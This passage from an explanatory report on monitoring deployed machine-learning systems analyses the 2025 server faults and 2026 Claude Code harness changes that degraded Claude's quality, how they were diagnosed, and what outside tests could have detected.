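The most common records mentioned in the seven sessions were summaries, which are not enough for reweighting. An analyst who knows only that the average message became longer cannot work out the error rate on long messages, because that requires the length and outcome of individual messages. Seven sessions are too few to estimate how common each practice is, and a group may have kept records that nobody mentioned.

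Several groups also said that their systems' actions prevented them from observing the outcomes they needed. If a website recommends one article, nobody learns how the reader would have responded to another. Others found it hard to connect a new model with business results, because many other things changed at the same time and the effects were small.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources on monitoring deployed systems, including 57 from outside academia, such as companies' pages about their tools. They found that existing tools automate much of the work of collecting data, detecting problems and sending alerts, but people still do much of the investigation. Most monitoring focuses on the model's inputs and outputs, and no source covered a whole system from raw data to business results. A tool may therefore alert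 the retailer that the assistant is filing more messages under returns, but staff still have to find out whether the assistant is making mistakes or customers are returning more shoes.

For systems with tools, the final reply is an especially incomplete record. If the assistant gives the wrong delivery date, it may have looked up the wrong order, received an outdated record or misread a correct one. Naveed and colleagues note that monitoring has to assess the search for information separately from the answer based on it. An agent can also reach a correct answer through unnecessary or unsafe steps, which only a log of the steps would show.

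Evidence that monitoring tools work is scarce. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only 9 reported an evaluation in live use. The reviewers had already excluded methods with no link to practitioners or real deployments, so purely academic proposals don't explain the shortage of live tests. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside the academic literature and from vendors' own claims.

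## Two diagnosed declines in Claude's quality, 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic confirmed both declines and traced them to causes outside the models' weights, in 2025 to the servers that ran the models and in 2026 to Claude Code, its coding agent. Both postmortems (reports on what went wrong) are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot inspect its servers or weights, so users' records are only a partial check.

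### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are its large, medium and small models.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
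| Servers dropped the most probable token | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some ordinary short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. These requests got worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why. The fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests was much lower on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock.

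The corrupted probabilities came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. An English answer could contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

Anthropic had already noticed in December 2024 that the most probable token was sometimes dropped at temperature 0. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, set some steps to run in 32 bits for speed. Steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could therefore identify different ones. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem.

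The workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

Suppose the model's weights give "returns" a 70% probability of being the next word, "refunds" 20% and "orders" 10%. If "returns" drops out, the other two keep their two-to-one ratio, so the model writes "refunds" 67% of the time and "orders" 33%, but never "returns", the most probable word.

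### Why the 2025 diagnosis took weeks

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

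Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 messages each and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, go to the wrong servers. If the router chose a server independently for each message, about a third of users would get at least one bad answer, usually only one. If it kept each user on the same server, eight users would get 50 bad answers each and the rest would get none. The average quality is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing a few users are certain the model has got worse and nearly everyone else disagrees.

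A fault this rare is also hard to detect with a noisy benchmark. Suppose a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in the SWE-bench study, testers would need about 1,400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points and four runs of each version are enough. The tests would also have to go through the same router as customers' requests.

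Because the faults overlapped, repairing one did not end the complaints. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier status notice in which Anthropic blamed a software rollout for 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 and said it had reversed the rollout for that model. The dates match those of the corrupted probabilities, which continued on Sonnet 4 for several more days. Meanwhile, the change of 29 August was sending more Sonnet requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic saw the jump in complaints that day but did not immediately connect it with the change, which seemed routine.

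Complaints on social media are a poor guide to the cause of a decline. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that talk of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1. But Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits at about the same time, which may have made users more critical in general.

Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, accepting a small loss of speed. It also added a check for unexpected characters, developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

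### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) attributes the later decline to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
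| System prompt told the model to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. Anthropic had found "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort in testing, but decided that saving time and tokens was worth the loss. It later called this the wrong tradeoff. Users could choose high effort, but most kept the default.

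The date of the reversal is less clear than the table suggests. According to VentureBeat, Claude Code's changelog for 7 April lists business customers, cloud platforms and people with their own API keys, but not individual subscribers, who may have stayed at medium effort for longer.

Anthropic started deleting earlier reasoning to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model later. Anthropic's servers also store a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. When a user has been away for over an hour, the cache has expired and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore planned to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned.

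Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Suppose the model decides on turn 5 to leave a function alone because another program depends on it. By turn 8 that reasoning has been deleted, and the model may change the function. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

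The instruction to be brief limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effects on a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

That is the only measured drop Anthropic has published for the three changes. The company does not say whether 3% means percentage points, how many runs it made or how many other tests showed no drop. The result could therefore be due to chance, though the matching drop for two models makes that less likely.

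### Why internal tests missed the 2026 bug

The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. But Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open, and he estimates that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. Tests made up mostly of new sessions would therefore be a poor measure of the results he gets.

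Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One affected only Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code, with the related code for context, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

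Other developers have similar gaps in their testing. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined Qwen Code CLI, another coding agent. The agent's public test suite checked that its functions worked but did not measure how many tasks it solved or how many tokens it used. Two releases that raised token use by 139% and 182% passed every automated check.

Anthropic now plans to test every system prompt change on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

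### How the unaffected API narrowed the search

Claude Code sends its requests to Claude through Anthropic's API, the same interface other companies' software uses. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers behind it were unaffected. If the same model still does well on direct API requests, the likely cause of the decline is something Claude Code adds or removes, such as the effort setting, the stored reasoning or the system prompt.

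The list of affected products supported the same conclusion. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes an Anthropic-affiliated account as saying that Cowork, an assistant for office work, declined too because it runs on Claude Code's Agent SDK.

This comparison is a crossed experiment with one model and two harnesses, but it could not show which of the changes was responsible. Its result also depends on what the direct requests contained, because short questions would not reveal a server fault that appears only in long conversations with many tool calls. Anthropic has not published the tests it used to rule out an API fault, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they were.

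### What users measured

The most detailed outside evidence is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which analyses 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The model read 6.6 files per edit from 30 January to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March.

Most of the fall came before 4 March, so Anthropic's three changes cannot explain it. VentureBeat reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, pointed to an earlier change in a public reply. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason. Users who moved to Opus 4.6 from an older model also got different weights, so the analysis could have recorded a change of model as well as settings.

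Adaptive thinking may have caused some of the errors. Posting as bcherny, Cherny told another user that every request in five of that user's sessions had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused the errors. The model had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning and had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user reported a big improvement, while the user with the five sessions reported similarly poor results. Anthropic's postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

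The analysis has weaknesses. Claude wrote it, and it covers only one user's projects. In early March that user went from running one to three sessions at a time to more than five or ten, so the work had changed too. The analysis also reports that a filter for phrases such as "good stopping point" triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user built the filter in response to such phrases, so the lack of earlier triggers is weak evidence.

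The analysis also estimates that the model's reasoning was 67% shorter by late February, and Cherny agreed that adaptive thinking would have affected this. But he disputed the analysis's link between the decline and a setting introduced at about that time, saying the setting hid the reasoning from users without reducing it. This objection applies less to the count of files read, which does not depend on whether the reasoning was visible.

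Other users' experiences varied. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Microsoft researcher who got careless work even at maximum effort. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Issue*, several people who split their work into small, well-specified tasks had noticed no decline. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) mentions the theory that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company TrustedSec claimed a 47% drop in code quality, but does not explain how the company calculated it.

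One widely shared report of a drop in Claude's accuracy came mostly from a change in the test data. On 12 April, the makers of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reports that the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mainly because of a single invented answer. Nobody had repeated the runs.

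### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality because it was short of computing power. The company denied this in both years. It did acknowledge strain on its servers, and on 26 March, the day it introduced the deletion bug, it announced that subscribers would reach their usage limits sooner at busy times. These facts make the suspicion understandable, but they are not evidence that Anthropic reduced quality on purpose. The motive would not change how the fault is classified, though it could affect how likely a similar change is in future.

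The repairs may also have been incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the one it had added. Other users complained that Claude Code passes some tasks to the smaller Haiku model, which would mean they get a different model for those tasks under the same product name. The postmortem does not discuss this complaint.

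### Classifying the six causes

The next table assigns each cause to a source and gives a comparison that would have isolated it, with everything else held fixed.

| Cause | Source | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Environment or model | The same short prompts on both kinds of server |
| Corrupted probabilities | Model | The old and new server settings |
| Dropped token | Model | The same calculation on a TPU and an ordinary processor, at several batch sizes |
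| Lower default effort | Environment | Medium and high effort on the same tasks |
| Deleted reasoning | Environment | The old and new releases in sessions resumed after an idle hour |
| Instruction to be brief | Environment | The system prompt with and without that instruction |

The routing fault is on the border between a change in the environment and a change in the model. It counts as environment because the router only chose where to send each request. But if the long-context servers performed different calculations with the same weights, the affected users were in effect using a different model.

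Anthropic called all three 2025 faults infrastructure bugs. In this report, the corrupted probabilities and the dropped token both count as model changes because they altered how the servers turned an input into an output.

Reasoning effort is also borderline, since it controls how much the model writes before it answers. It counts as part of the environment here because Claude Code chose the setting and sent it with each request. If Anthropic had changed the default on its own servers, customers who used the API directly could have mistaken the change for a new model.

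The instruction to be brief is clearly part of the environment, but its effect was hard to separate from the model's. Anthropic introduced it on the same day as Opus 4.7, partly because that model tended to write too much. A user who switched to Opus 4.7 that day received a new model and a new prompt together.

### What outside tests could have detected

Black-box tests of the API would probably have missed the routing fault at first. If the router treated each request separately, a check of 15 requests, as in the border-input method, would have had an 11% chance of including a misrouted request at the initial rate of 0.8%, and a 93% chance in the worst hour. Even a misrouted request might have gone unnoticed, because its answer could have begun with the usual token.

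Comparing the served model with a trusted copy is better suited to detecting the two token faults. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) run a reference copy with the same random seed as the server and check whether the server's tokens match those the copy would produce. Their method reliably detected errors in token selection and simulated bugs. Customers could not use it on Claude because they do not have the weights, but Anthropic could.

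The 2026 changes were in Claude Code, so tests of the API should not have detected them, and tests of Claude Code itself were needed. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* reports that MarginLab, an independent group, had built a tracker for this in response to the 2025 postmortem. The tracker ran the public version of Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. In early April, a commenter on Hacker News said it showed no problem.

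The tracker ran too few tasks to reliably detect a drop as small as the one Anthropic measured. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports a typical pass rate of about 54% for Opus 4.6 on tasks from the same benchmark. At that rate, the 95% confidence interval for 50 independent tasks extends 14 points either way. Combining the four days that the instruction to be brief lasted gives 200 tasks and an interval of 7 points either way, which is still more than twice the drop.

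Switching to the new model would also have hidden the drop. Brown, who sells access to several companies' models, recorded a pass rate of about 65% for Opus 4.7. A tracker that switched models on 16 April could have shown a large improvement even though the new instruction made results slightly worse.

A large change in a harness can also leave pass rates almost unchanged. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with a year-old release of Claude Code that did not turn on extended reasoning by default. The model produced no reasoning tokens but passed 34 of 45 tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in control runs with the current release. A sample of 45 tasks is too small to rule out a difference of several points, and Opus 4.6 might have depended more on its reasoning than Opus 5 does.

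The deletion bug would have been even harder to detect with a tracker, because coding benchmarks normally run each task without a break. To trigger the bug, testers would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour, then give the model further work that depended on its earlier reasoning.
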